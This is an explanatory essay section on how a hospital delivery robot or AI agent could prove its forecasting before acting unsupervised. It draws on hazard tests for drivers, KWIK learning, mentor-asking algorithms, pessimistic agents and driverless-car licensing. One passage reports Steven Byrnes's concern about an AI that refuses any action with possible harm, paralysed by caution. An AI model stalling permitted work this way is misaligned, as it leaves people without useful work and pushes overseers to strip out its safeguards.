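Across 55 models, planning success had a rank correlation of −0.84 with decision-relevant error but only −0.25 with total error. Two models had almost the same total error (0.151 and 0.152), but one succeeded 97 percent of the time and the other 37 percent, because the second model's errors were mostly in the decision-relevant numbers. The experiment was designed to show this contrast clearly, since the planner ignored the six distractions.

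Applying the measure outside a grid world is harder. Wang and colleagues reported a negative result when they estimated the weights from a learned model instead of calculating them exactly. The weights also depend on the task. In a second version of the game, colour determined which of two goals was safe, so a model that ignored colour led the agent into a hazard, although ignoring it had been harmless before. A hospital's assessor would similarly have to decide which forecasts matter for each kind of delivery. Whether a ward has anyone free to unload matters a lot for a blood sample but hardly at all for an empty test run.

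### Hazard tests for learner drivers

Licensing authorities already require people to pass a test of foresight. Since 2002, learner drivers in Britain have had to pass a hazard perception test before they can drive alone. They watch clips filmed from a driver's seat and press a button when they notice a hazard developing, such as a cyclist who will have to swerve around a parked car. Earlier responses earn more points.

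Several studies have compared performance on such tests with later crashes. In Britain, a 2008 study by Wells and colleagues, reviewed by Helman and colleagues, estimated that introducing the test reduced new drivers' first-year accidents on public roads, excluding those at low speed, by 11.3 percent. For accidents in which the driver accepted some blame, the estimate was 17.4 percent. Both estimates are uncertain, because their lower 95 percent confidence bounds are only 0.3 and 3 percent. Helman and colleagues presume that the test helped mainly by encouraging learners to practise spotting hazards, so the figures don't show how much it reduced accidents by keeping unready drivers off the road.

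*Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (Boufous, Ivers and colleagues, 2011) linked questionnaires from 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24 in New South Wales to their test records and police-reported crashes. Drivers who had failed the hazard perception test at least twice had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed first time (95 percent interval 1.27 to 2.63). The relative risk was similar, at 1.79, for drivers who had failed the practical driving test at least four times. The researchers adjusted for background, behaviour and experience of learning to drive, but people who repeatedly fail tests may differ from others in ways the questionnaires did not measure.

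Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015) found in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* that Queensland drivers who failed the test were 25 percent more likely to crash while driving in the following year (interval 6 to 48 percent), after adjusting for age, sex and how much they drove. The researchers derived the pass mark statistically rather than fixing it in advance, which may have made the test look somewhat better. However, SWOV's *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training* notes that people who fail in Queensland face another year of restrictions, including a ban on driving in the dark. Those restrictions may have prevented some crashes and hidden part of the difference.

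A 25 percent difference in crash rates is a weak basis for deciding about any one driver. If 4 percent of those who passed had a crash in the next year, 5 percent of those who failed would have one. Making the other 95 percent of those who failed wait would not have prevented any crashes that year.

A study by Ventsislavova, Sucha and colleagues (2026) raises a further doubt. They tried two kinds of hazard test for possible use in Czech licensing. One measured how fast drivers reacted to hazards, and the other measured how well they predicted what would happen next. Experienced drivers beat novices on both, but only the reaction test distinguished drivers who had been in collisions from those who had not. The prediction test is closer to what an agent must demonstrate under the requirement. The researchers suggest that the difference may lie in what drivers decide to do after perceiving a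 hazard.

*Driver2020* (Helman and Weekley, 2024), a large randomised trial, also found that learners offered extra hazard training had no fewer self-reported collisions in their first year of driving. However, only 3 to 16 percent of people took up each kind of help offered in the trial. The comparison group also had to pass the national hazard test, for which nearly all candidates already practise, so the trial provides little evidence about what would happen without the test.

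These studies support the second premise only modestly. People who are worse at anticipating hazards seem to crash more often, but poor anticipation is one of several causes. An agent might depend on anticipation more than a driver does, because drivers can also rely on a lifetime's experience of how people behave.

### From the trial period to ordinary work

If the robot has correctly predicted how a door behaves on 200 supervised trips, its next prediction for that door will probably be right too. The third premise is therefore plausible as long as the trial conditions stay the same.

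The robot's presence can change the setting. Porters may tolerate a slow robot for a month and then start locking it in rooms, as some did at the Danish hospital. Ending supervision can also change the setting. Helman and colleagues describe records of 40,661 new drivers in Nova Scotia, who had very few collisions while learning under supervision. Their collision rate jumped once they could drive alone, then fell by a third between the first month and the sixth. A person walking beside the robot may clear its path or warn visitors, so forecasts that were accurate on those trips could be wrong once the robot travels alone.

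The trial may also miss the worst events. If a hospital has to evacuate a ward about once every three years, a four-week trial has less than a 3 percent chance of including an evacuation. A perfect record on ordinary days provides almost no direct evidence about what the robot will do during an evacuation.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves an extreme version of this point. Suppose the robot's software receives a fire-alarm signal *v*, which is 0 throughout the trial. One model ignores *v*, and another is identical except that it adds *Wv* to its output, where *W* is a large weight. During the trial, *Wv* is 0, so both models make the same predictions, with the same accuracy, calibration and coverage. No test that uses only these predictions can tell the models apart better than chance. When the alarm sounds,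 *v* becomes 1 and the second model's predictions may be badly wrong.

The proof shows that such a pair can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary models often have such hidden faults. An assessor could expose this one by holding a fire drill, since *v* would then be 1 during part of the trial. Drills can reveal faults only under conditions that somebody thinks to stage, so Shakhovska and colleagues also recommend inspecting how strongly a model's output depends on each input. Their method would reveal the large weight on *v* even if the alarm never sounded, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a manufacturer may refuse.

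A good record is therefore evidence about conditions like those in the trial, and it becomes weaker as the robot's role in the building grows. It can justify letting the robot carry linen along corridors where it has already worked, but not letting it choose its own route during an evacuation.

### The cost of waiting

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what the agent would have done in the meantime. Suppose a gate delays the robot by *T* days, and each day of its work would have been worth *b*. If the gate lowers the probability of an accident by Δ*p*, and the accident would do harm *C*, waiting is worthwhile when

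Δ*p* × *C* > *b* × *T*.

If the robot would save ten hours of staff time a day and the gate takes 30 days, waiting loses 300 hours. If the gate lowers the chance of an injury by one percentage point, the injury would have to be worse than losing 30,000 hours of staff time for the wait to be worthwhile. That might be true of a broken hip but not of a bruise. However, the robot may save no time. In Siwek and Świetlicka's hospital simulation, transport by people alone was the least late on average, so a delay there would have done little harm to punctuality.

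Driverless cars are the best-known case in which waiting might lead to many deaths. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) estimates US road deaths from assumptions about how quickly people adopt the cars, how much more people travel, and how safe the cars are at first and later on. RAND, the research organisation where Kalra and Groves did this work, describes two of their scenarios.

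| Assumption or result | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First year on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first, compared with an average human driver | 10 percent safer | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90 percent safer by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time until the cars drive 80 percent of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

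In these scenarios, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Kalra and Groves of RAND examined 500 possible futures and found none in which waiting for large safety gains led to fewer deaths in the long term; at best, the numbers were comparable. Much of the difference comes from the assumption that self-driving cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, so a ban on selling them also delays the improvement.

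The scenarios did not come true on schedule, because nobody could buy such a car in 2020. They also leave out a possible public backlash. Kalra said that one crash could halt the industry and that the right policy probably lies between the two. Her husband was president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle developer, when the report came out. RAND states that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.

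The estimate is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection but a weaker one against testing. The early scenario assumes that the cars are 10 percent safer than human drivers when they go on sale, and RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to find that out beforehand. If they were 10 percent more dangerous instead, early sales would increase deaths at first. The requirement's threshold can also be far below perfection, and a few weeks of forecasting in a new city is a much shorter delay than 20 years.

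A gate can also fail because it is too strict for anyone to keep using. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised this problem in an online discussion of a proposed AI that would refuse any action that even one plausible hypothesis predicted would cause major harm. Another participant objected that doing nothing can also be harmful. Byrnes replied that an AI sometimes paralysed by indecision could still do valuable work, as long as nobody puts it in charge of an emergency such as a fire on an aeroplane. He was more worried about an AI that never finds a safe enough action, because its programmers would probably keep making it less cautious until it did something useful, and by then it might no longer be safe.

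The same could happen in the hospital. If the robot has sat in its charging station for three months because it can't forecast lift traffic well enough, its owner will want a lower threshold. This is harder if an outside assessor sets the threshold beforehand, but the assessor may face the same pressure, especially if the hospital pays them. Letting the robot do other useful work before it meets the standard for lifts, such as carrying linen along a single floor at night, would ease the pressure.

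## How an agent can learn to predict before it may act freely

The requirement bans only unsupervised action, so an agent can still gather evidence under supervision. A robot that has never braked on a hospital's waxed floor has no record of how far it slides there, and only braking on that floor can produce one. If the hospital banned the robot from moving until it could predict this distance accurately, the ban could never end. Someone still has to choose how the robot will gather its evidence, and some ways are much riskier than others.

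### Why the agent can't just try everything

Most learning algorithms that guarantee good performance try every kind of behaviour and keep what works. This is fine if the agent can recover from its mistakes. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to show what goes wrong when it can't. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing the agent has observed distinguishes them, so no algorithm can guarantee a good outcome without further assumptions.

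*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a related result about agents that explore anyway. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its performance eventually approaches the best it can still achieve. Such an agent must keep trying everything, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to cause. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

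This standard is also weak because of the words "still possible". Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent stuck in Hell meets it, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Likewise, a robot that had broken a patient's hip could meet it by driving well afterwards.

### Five sources of evidence

The robot has safer ways to learn than trial and error. The table lists them roughly in order of risk.

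| Source | What the robot could learn | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Watching in shadow mode | When meal carts block a corridor | How people react when it drives in |
| Records of other vehicles | How often carts cause jams in quiet and busy periods | The effects of actions that nobody recorded |
| Simulation | What might follow from rare or dangerous commands | Whether the simulator's assumptions hold in this building |
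| Reversible probes | How far it slides when it brakes at low speed in an empty corridor | How far it slides at full speed with a load |
| Acting with a person it can ask | How a ward reacts to real deliveries | What happens when nobody is there to help |

Reading old records and watching add no risk, and simulation adds none until somebody relies on the results. The hospital should therefore get what it can from these three sources before it lets the robot move. To use the other two sparingly, the robot has to tell which facts it still lacks.

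### Knows what it knows

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a type of learner that can do this. Their framework is usually called KWIK, after the paper's title. The learner receives a series of inputs *x*, such as routes, and has to predict an output *y* for each, such as the travel time. It starts with a set *H* of possible rules for turning inputs into outputs, and the framework assumes that the true rule is in *H*. For each input, the learner either states a prediction *ŷ* or answers "I don't know". It must meet two conditions:

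- Every prediction must be accurate, with |*ŷ* − *y*| ≤ ε. A single inaccurate prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run may be at most δ.
- The learner may answer "I don't know" at most *B*(ε, δ) times, however long the run lasts.

After each "I don't know", the learner observes the outcome, possibly with random error. Ideally, the limit *B* grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

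A KWIK learner's inputs may arrive in any order, even one that an adversary chooses. This matters because an agent's actions affect which inputs it receives next. A robot that starts using a new corridor will face situations it did not meet on earlier trips, and a KWIK learner must still predict accurately there or output "I don't know."

Li and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly walks from a start to a goal by one of three paths. Three numbers describe each stretch of path, and the stretch's cost is their weighted sum. The agent knows the numbers but not the weights, which are 1, 2 and 0. It first takes the middle path, which has four stretches described by (1, 1, 1) and one by (1, 0, 0). Those four cost 3 each and the other costs 1, so the path costs 13.

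An ordinary learner might now guess that all three weights are 1, which fits both observations. It would then estimate a cost of 14 for each of the other paths and take the middle one forever, even though the top path costs only 12.

A KWIK learner instead works out which costs follow from what it has observed. The bottom path has a stretch described by (0, 1, 1), which equals (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0). The learner can therefore calculate, without walking the path, that the stretch must cost 3 − 1 = 2 and the whole path 14. The top path includes stretches described by (0, 0, 1), which no combination of the observed stretches can produce, so the learner answers "I don't know". When it tries the top path, it finds that these stretches cost nothing. It can then calculate all three weights and predict the cost of any path. With *d* numbers per stretch, it has to explore at most *d* times.

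A delivery robot could use the same reasoning to predict how long a new trip will take, provided the trip combines corridors and lifts it has already used and the total time is the sum of their travel times.

### From "I don't know" to exploration

KWIK learning grew out of algorithms that explore efficiently, such as R-max. These algorithms separate the parts of the environment that the agent can predict accurately from the parts it can't, and plan as if the unknown parts were as good as possible. In the example, the agent provisionally assumes the unknown stretches cost nothing, so it tries the top path next. Each time, the agent either does nearly as well as it could or reaches something unknown and learns from it. The limited number of unknowns therefore limits how many poor choices it makes.

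This optimism would be dangerous near patients, because it would send the robot to the corridors it knows least about. Under the requirement, a robot that answers "I don't know" should use the fallback or ask a question. It then no longer explores on its own, so somebody else has to supply the missing answers.

### When the limit is too large to help

Even one probability can take many trials to learn. For an event such as a door opening, Li and colleagues give the limit

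*B*(ε, δ) = (1 / 2ε²) ln(2/δ).

With δ = 0.05, the robot needs 185 approaches to estimate the probability to within 10 percentage points and 738 to estimate it to within 5. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, the same method needs about 565 tries of each action in each state, or about 56,500 moves in total, to estimate every transition probability to within 10 points.

Some simple rules are much harder for a KWIK learner. Suppose a lift accepts the robot only when certain conditions all hold, such as the lift being empty and the alarm being off. The robot knows *n* conditions that might matter but not which ones do. A refusal shows only that at least one of the unmet conditions matters. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes could predict a refusal whenever it is unsure, and it would be wrong at most *n* + 1 times. A KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" on the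 order of 2^(*n*/2) times, which is about a thousand for 20 conditions and a million for 40. If wrongly expecting a refusal causes only a short wait, an assessor should probably tolerate that error and apply the strict standard only to errors that could hurt someone.

The accuracy guarantee also fails if the true rule is not in *H*, which is a serious risk in an unfamiliar building. Suppose every rule the robot considers implies that doors open for anyone who approaches, but the new doors open only for a badge. Because the rules all give the same prediction, the robot makes it confidently and is wrong. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, study learners whose rules only approximate the truth and find that learning can be substantially slower, even in simple problems. According to Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, it is hard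 to prove that KWIK learning works for anything more complex than a small set of experts or a linear formula, although Li and colleagues show how to combine simple learners into larger ones.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that has a mentor, such as a porter who accompanies the robot. At each step, the agent observes its situation *x* and either chooses an action *y* or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent does that. The payoff μ(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the action does not cause a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. Over *T* steps, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product

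μ(*x*₁, *y*₁) × μ(*x*₂, *y*₂) × … × μ(*x*_T, *y*_T).

A product of probabilities is a stricter measure than their average. If each of 1,000 trips is 99.9 percent safe, the chance that all are safe is only 37 percent.

The agent never observes these probabilities, because people can usually find out only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. All the agent's feedback comes from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to situations it did not ask about. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume what they call local generalization:

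|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* ‖*x* − *x*′‖.

Here *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between two situations, and *L* is a constant. Under this assumption, copying the mentor's action from a very similar situation is nearly as safe as asking again. For example, the way a porter passes three people in a corridor will probably also work for four.

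Local generalization depends on describing situations well. If the robot's description leaves out how slippery the floor is, the distance between a waxed corridor and an unwaxed one is zero, even though the robot should brake earlier in the waxed one.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption and a perfectly safe mentor, if the share of steps on which an agent asks questions shrinks to zero, then in the worst case its chance of avoiding catastrophe also falls to zero. In their construction, a single number between 0 and 1 describes each situation. They divide this range into sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, with no pattern from one section to the next, so the agent can only guess in sections where it has not asked.

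Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, *L* is 1, and the agent has asked about 1,000 of the sections. Each wrong guess has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000.

They also prove that an agent can avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, provided the mentor's behaviour is regular enough that an ordinary algorithm could learn it if mistakes were harmless. This guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent that matches a careless porter will be careless too. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

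### No regret and fewer questions

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to an agent that also has a task. Its actions can have permanent effects, nobody resets the environment after a mistake, and the agent may never meet the same situation twice. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same situation and each then faces the consequences of its own actions. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of nearly *T* after *T* steps.

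Their algorithm learns a default policy from the mentor's answers. Before acting, it measures the distance from the current situation to the nearest stored one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If that distance exceeds a threshold, it asks. Otherwise it follows the default policy, with an occasional random question so that the policy keeps improving. They prove that, as *T* grows,

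regret / *T* → 0 and number of questions / *T* → 0.

Learning theorists call the first condition "no regret". The agent may still make mistakes, but its average shortfall per step compared with the mentor approaches zero over time. Under the second condition, the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient. If there were no mentor, the agent would face the Heaven or Hell problem again, and the proof would need a different assumption, such as that every error is recoverable or that the agent already knows a safe policy.

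The agent may still need to ask an impractically large number of questions. The proven limits on both regret and questions grow roughly in proportion to *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is how many numbers describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the limits on questions are as follows.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed before the share falls to 1 percent |
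|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These are upper limits, and a real agent might ask far fewer questions. The agent in the proof starts with no data and learns only by asking. The paper suggests that giving it recorded data first could greatly reduce the number of questions, which is another reason to use the safer sources of evidence before supervised trips.

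A second weakness is that the algorithm has to measure distances between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which remains an open problem. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

Both of these algorithms learn what the mentor would do, not what will happen. This is enough to act safely in similar situations, but it does not show whether the agent understands the building. A hospital could test that understanding during the same supervised trips by having the robot record its forecasts before the porter answers each question. The assessor could then score the forecasts for the actions the porter chose, but not for those the porter avoided.

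### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that forecasts with many world models at once and updates the probability of each as observations arrive. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a level β. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case expected reward among those models, unlike R-max, which is optimistic about unfamiliar states.

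Suppose the robot gives 80 percent probability to a model in which a new shortcut is clear and 17 percent to one in which it is usually blocked. The shortcut is worth 0.9 in the first model and 0.2 in the second, while the usual route is worth 0.6 in both. With β = 0.75, the robot considers only the first model and takes the shortcut. With β = 0.95, it considers both and takes the usual route.

Such an agent avoids anything new, so it also needs a mentor. At each step, it randomly draws one world model and one guess about how the mentor behaves, favouring the more probable ones. It calculates how well the mentor would do in that model, and asks the mentor for help if the result beats the agent's worst-case estimate of its own performance by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking approaches zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as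 the mentor. It can do better if, for example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one yields more reward, because the agent learns to favour that one.

Their main safety result concerns any event *E* that has never happened, such as the robot knocking over a patient. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β) / *v*.

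Here *v* is the probability that the agent initially gives to a doomsday model that matches the real world exactly until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If *v* is 0.001 and β is 0.99999, the agent avoids causing *E* with probability at least 99 percent. Designers don't have to describe *E* or even think of it, as long as the agent's set of models includes the doomsday model.

The proof works because no observation can favor the true model over the doomsday model until *E* happens. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps considering the doomsday model. In that model, causing *E* makes all future reward zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

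A good record of forecasting ordinary days therefore can't persuade a sufficiently pessimistic agent to do something unprecedented, because the doomsday model has forecast those days equally well. Only the mentor can take such an action first. The result also covers harmless events, so the same agent might refuse to enter a courtyard that no robot has used before.

The pessimistic agent remains a theoretical ideal, because its calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models. The true world must be among the models, as in KWIK learning. The performance result holds only in the limit and does not show how long the agent takes to get there. Plaut and colleagues also note that results of this kind compare the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current state, so they leave out the lasting harm from earlier mistakes.

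### Spending steps on checking beliefs

Even harmless checks take time that an agent could spend on its task. *Ask the World Before Acting* measures this loss in three small simulated environments. One has tools that depend on each other, and two have spatial tasks, such as finding a way through a network of changing paths. The agent keeps a list of beliefs that become outdated as the environment changes. A probe reveals the true value of one item on the list but uses one step. The study compares seven policies.

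| Policy | What the agent checks |
|---|---|
| No-Probe | Nothing |
| Random-Probe | Beliefs chosen at random |
| Periodic-Probe | Beliefs at regular intervals |
| Self-Uncertainty | Beliefs in which it reports low confidence |
| EnvProbe-Simple | The belief with the highest priority score, if the score passes a threshold |
| EnvProbe-Judge | The same, but a second language model can overrule the choice |
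| Oracle-Probe | Beliefs that the experimenters know to be wrong |

The priority score adds up the belief's importance to the task, its relevance to the next action, the time since its last check and the agent's reported uncertainty. On the tool tasks, agents using EnvProbe-Simple finished with 43.1 percent of their beliefs correct, compared with 31.3 percent for Periodic-Probe. On the spatial tasks, the figures were 34.1 and 30.3 percent.

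These gains warrant caution. They are measured against checking at regular intervals, and in one of the paper's comparisons on spatial tasks, agents that never probed had 38.7 percent of their beliefs correct, more than agents using either method. On the tool tasks, the paper reports that none of EnvProbe-Simple's probes corrected a wrong belief. It attributes this to limitations of its scorer, but a count of zero is hard to reconcile with a gain of nearly 12 points. The agent was also GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

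The cost to the task was clearer. When the researchers removed reported uncertainty from the priority score, the share of correct beliefs on the tool tasks rose to 48.8 percent, but task success fell from 20.5 to 8.2 percent. The paper also derives a general limit. If a task needs *K* useful actions, the agent has *H* steps and spends *P* of them on probes, and each remaining action is useful with probability at most η, then the chance of success is at most

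η (*H* − *P*) / *K*.

With 30 steps, 12 useful actions needed and η = 0.5, the chance of success is at most 83 percent after 10 probes and at most 42 percent after 20. Probing can still be worthwhile if it makes the remaining actions more useful.

Checking only the beliefs in which the agent reports low confidence saves steps but misses the wrong beliefs it is confident about. If the agent has ten wrong beliefs and is confident about six of them, this policy can correct at most four. An assessor should therefore choose some checks regardless of the agent's confidence.

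A hospital can avoid part of the trade-off by having the robot do most of its checking before it makes any deliveries. But a robot that tests its brakes on a waxed floor might hit someone, while the probes in these experiments could not hurt anyone because they only read a value.

### Where an agent can prove itself safely

An agent can demonstrate competence with almost no risk by forecasting events that happen without it, such as lift traffic. It can do the same by forecasting the effects of its own actions if those effects follow from what it has already observed, as in the path example, or if people can easily undo them. Software agents often have an advantage because engineers can let an agent work on a copy of a database and delete the copy afterwards. The copy is less useful for forecasting how customers will react to an email, and engineers can't take the email back once customers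 have read it.

When harm is possible, the agent can learn at lower, though not zero, risk if a competent person is present. The robot might travel through a busy ward with a porter who can stop it. This works best if the ward resembles places where the porter has already shown the robot what to do, and if its sensors detect the differences that matter.

An agent can't safely demonstrate competence at an action that is irreversible, can't be rehearsed realistically, and may have to be taken without a mentor present. An example is a hospital robot driving through a smoke-filled corridor during an evacuation. A fire drill can test the doors, the lifts and the route to the holding room, but not how frightened people will move in the smoke. The hospital should plan a fallback for that situation, such as having the robot stop clear of the exits.

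## How driverless cars are admitted to new cities

Companies that run driverless taxis face the same problem as the delivery robot, but on public roads, where mistakes can kill people. A car that drives well in Phoenix will meet different junctions, weather and driving habits in Miami. The companies and their regulators admit cars to new places in stages, much as the requirement would, but they mostly judge how the car drives and rarely check what it predicts will happen.

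### Waymo's sequence

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, starts in a new region with a small fleet that is closed to the public. Specialists first drive the cars manually, which gives the software information about the area. The cars then drive themselves with a specialist aboard, who reports anything unusual in the local traffic to the engineers. Meanwhile, the engineers run the software in a virtual replica of the area to measure how well it generalises.

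Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* describes the later steps. It announced driverless operations in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in November 2025. The company compares its cars' driving in the new city with a "proven baseline", looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where necessary. It then lets the cars drive without anyone at the wheel, and admits public riders some months later.

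The comparison with a baseline is the step most like a test for unfamiliarity. If the cars braked hard once every 200 miles in Phoenix but once every 120 miles in Miami, the software would probably be predicting something in Miami poorly, even if there had been no crashes. Waymo does not specify in the announcement which measures it compares or how large a difference would delay the next step.

Tesla opened its Austin service to selected riders in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began some rides without the employee in January 2026. Waymo, by contrast, does not carry the public until its cars have driven alone for a while, although both approaches expose people on the street to the cars.

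Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes twelve criteria that the company applies before it enters a new area, changes safety-relevant software or introduces a new vehicle. They cover whether the car meets its stated requirements and performs well in the intended place and use, and whether the company has reduced the known risks and can detect new ones. An internal steering committee and safety board help keep the remaining risk within targets set beforehand.

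Before deploying its cars, Waymo judges their readiness "predictively" by forecasting how safely they will drive, and it later checks the forecast against data from the road. But the company makes this forecast, and a car could meet the target without anyone having examined the car's own predictions about Miami's drivers.

Such predictions are also hard to check in a single city. Suppose Waymo predicted two injury crashes in its first million miles in a new city. Even if that rate were right, there would be a 14 percent chance of no such crashes and a 14 percent chance of four or more, so only a large error would be obvious. Because Waymo makes the prediction, sets the target and compares the results, outsiders have to trust it at each step unless a regulator asks for more information.

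### California's test miles

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require a company to test with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each phase has a minimum mileage, with a lower minimum for companies that want to change the conditions of an existing permit.

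| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver | Driverless miles before commercial service | Miles before a change of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed, such as a campus shuttle | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

The miles must be driven where the company wants to operate. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, which covers testing, requires them "throughout the operational design domain", and the DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* sets the same condition for commercial service. A company that wants to operate in central San Francisco can't qualify by driving around an empty suburb. To extend its driverless tests to a new area later, it must first test there with a safety driver.

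As an exception, manufacturers of heavy vehicles may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in each phase outside California, in an identical or "comparable" domain. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes comparable domains as similar in road types, speeds, lane use, climate, signs and markings. This list omits traffic characteristics, which are part of the definition of an identical domain, so a truck might complete most of its miles among drivers who behave quite differently from Californians.

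The mileage rule also sets no minimum for each condition within the domain. If it rains during 5 percent of a light vehicle's test miles, the company will have 2,500 miles of evidence about driving in rain. A company that tests mainly in July will encounter few school buses.

California's other conditions resemble parts of the requirement more closely. A manufacturer must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the declared domain. It must also describe how the cars detect weather they can't handle and what they do then, such as moving out of traffic and stopping.

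The department also asks for a description of the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. This must cover the safety of the hardware, software and operations, including risks specific to machine learning. The department may bring in outside experts to review it. The manufacturer must describe how the evidence supports its argument, but need not submit all the evidence. According to the law firm Covington, the department must find that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" before it permits a commercial service, but the rules don't define this term.

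California's Department of Motor Vehicles used to require companies to report every disengagement, meaning every time a test car left autonomous mode, even for routine or precautionary reasons. The department concluded that these reports gave little insight into safety. A company with cautious test drivers would have more disengagements than one whose drivers waited until the last moment, even if the cars were equally good. Companies now report collisions, hard braking, driverless cars that get stuck, and cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably.

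The new measures are harder to manipulate but may miss some wrong predictions. Suppose a test driver brakes because the car is about to pull out in front of a cyclist it predicted would turn off. If every component is working as designed, the company might not have to report this as a system failure. A hard-braking report might record the incident, but without the car's prediction. An assessor could learn more from that prediction than from the braking about how the car would handle the next junction.

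### What 50,000 clean miles can show

Suppose a car crashes at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, and each crash is independent of the others. The probability of no crashes in *n* miles is then

P(no crashes) = e^(−*rn*).

This falls to 5 percent when *rn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After *n* miles without a crash, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For California's 50,000 miles it gives

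3 / 50,000 = 1 crash per 16,700 miles.

US drivers average 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about one per 526,000 miles, according to *Driving to Safety* (2016) by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash.

Even this weak bound assumes more than California requires, because the mileage rule sets a minimum distance but no maximum number of crashes. The department considers crashes separately. In the first phase, a safety driver also prevents some crashes, so a clean record reflects the performance of the car and the driver together. In the next phase, the car operates without the driver.

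Kalra and Paddock calculated how far cars would have to drive to match the human averages.

| Event | US average per 100 million miles | Miles without any event to show a rate no worse than average | Miles to estimate the rate to within 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |

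A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish that cars are safe before they go on sale, and that developers also need other methods.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale in each city. If a company had 100 driverless cars in Miami and each drove 150 miles a day, they would have to go about three and a half months without a reported crash to show that they crash no more often than people do. Another driver would probably run into one of them before then. Most of these miles would also come after the company had removed its safety drivers, even though the evidence should inform that decision.

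### Waymo's record and Koopman's criticism

Waymo's cars had driven about 270 million miles by September 2026, enough to answer some questions that were unanswerable when Kalra and Paddock wrote. The company said in 2025 that its cars were in 11 times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. A record of this size is much better evidence about serious injuries than about deaths, because serious injuries are far more common.

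In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, called Waymo's claims to be saving lives "hype". He estimated that the company would need 300 million miles without a death to match human drivers. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, or 13 million miles a year at five miles per ride. At that pace, 300 million miles would have taken about 23 years.

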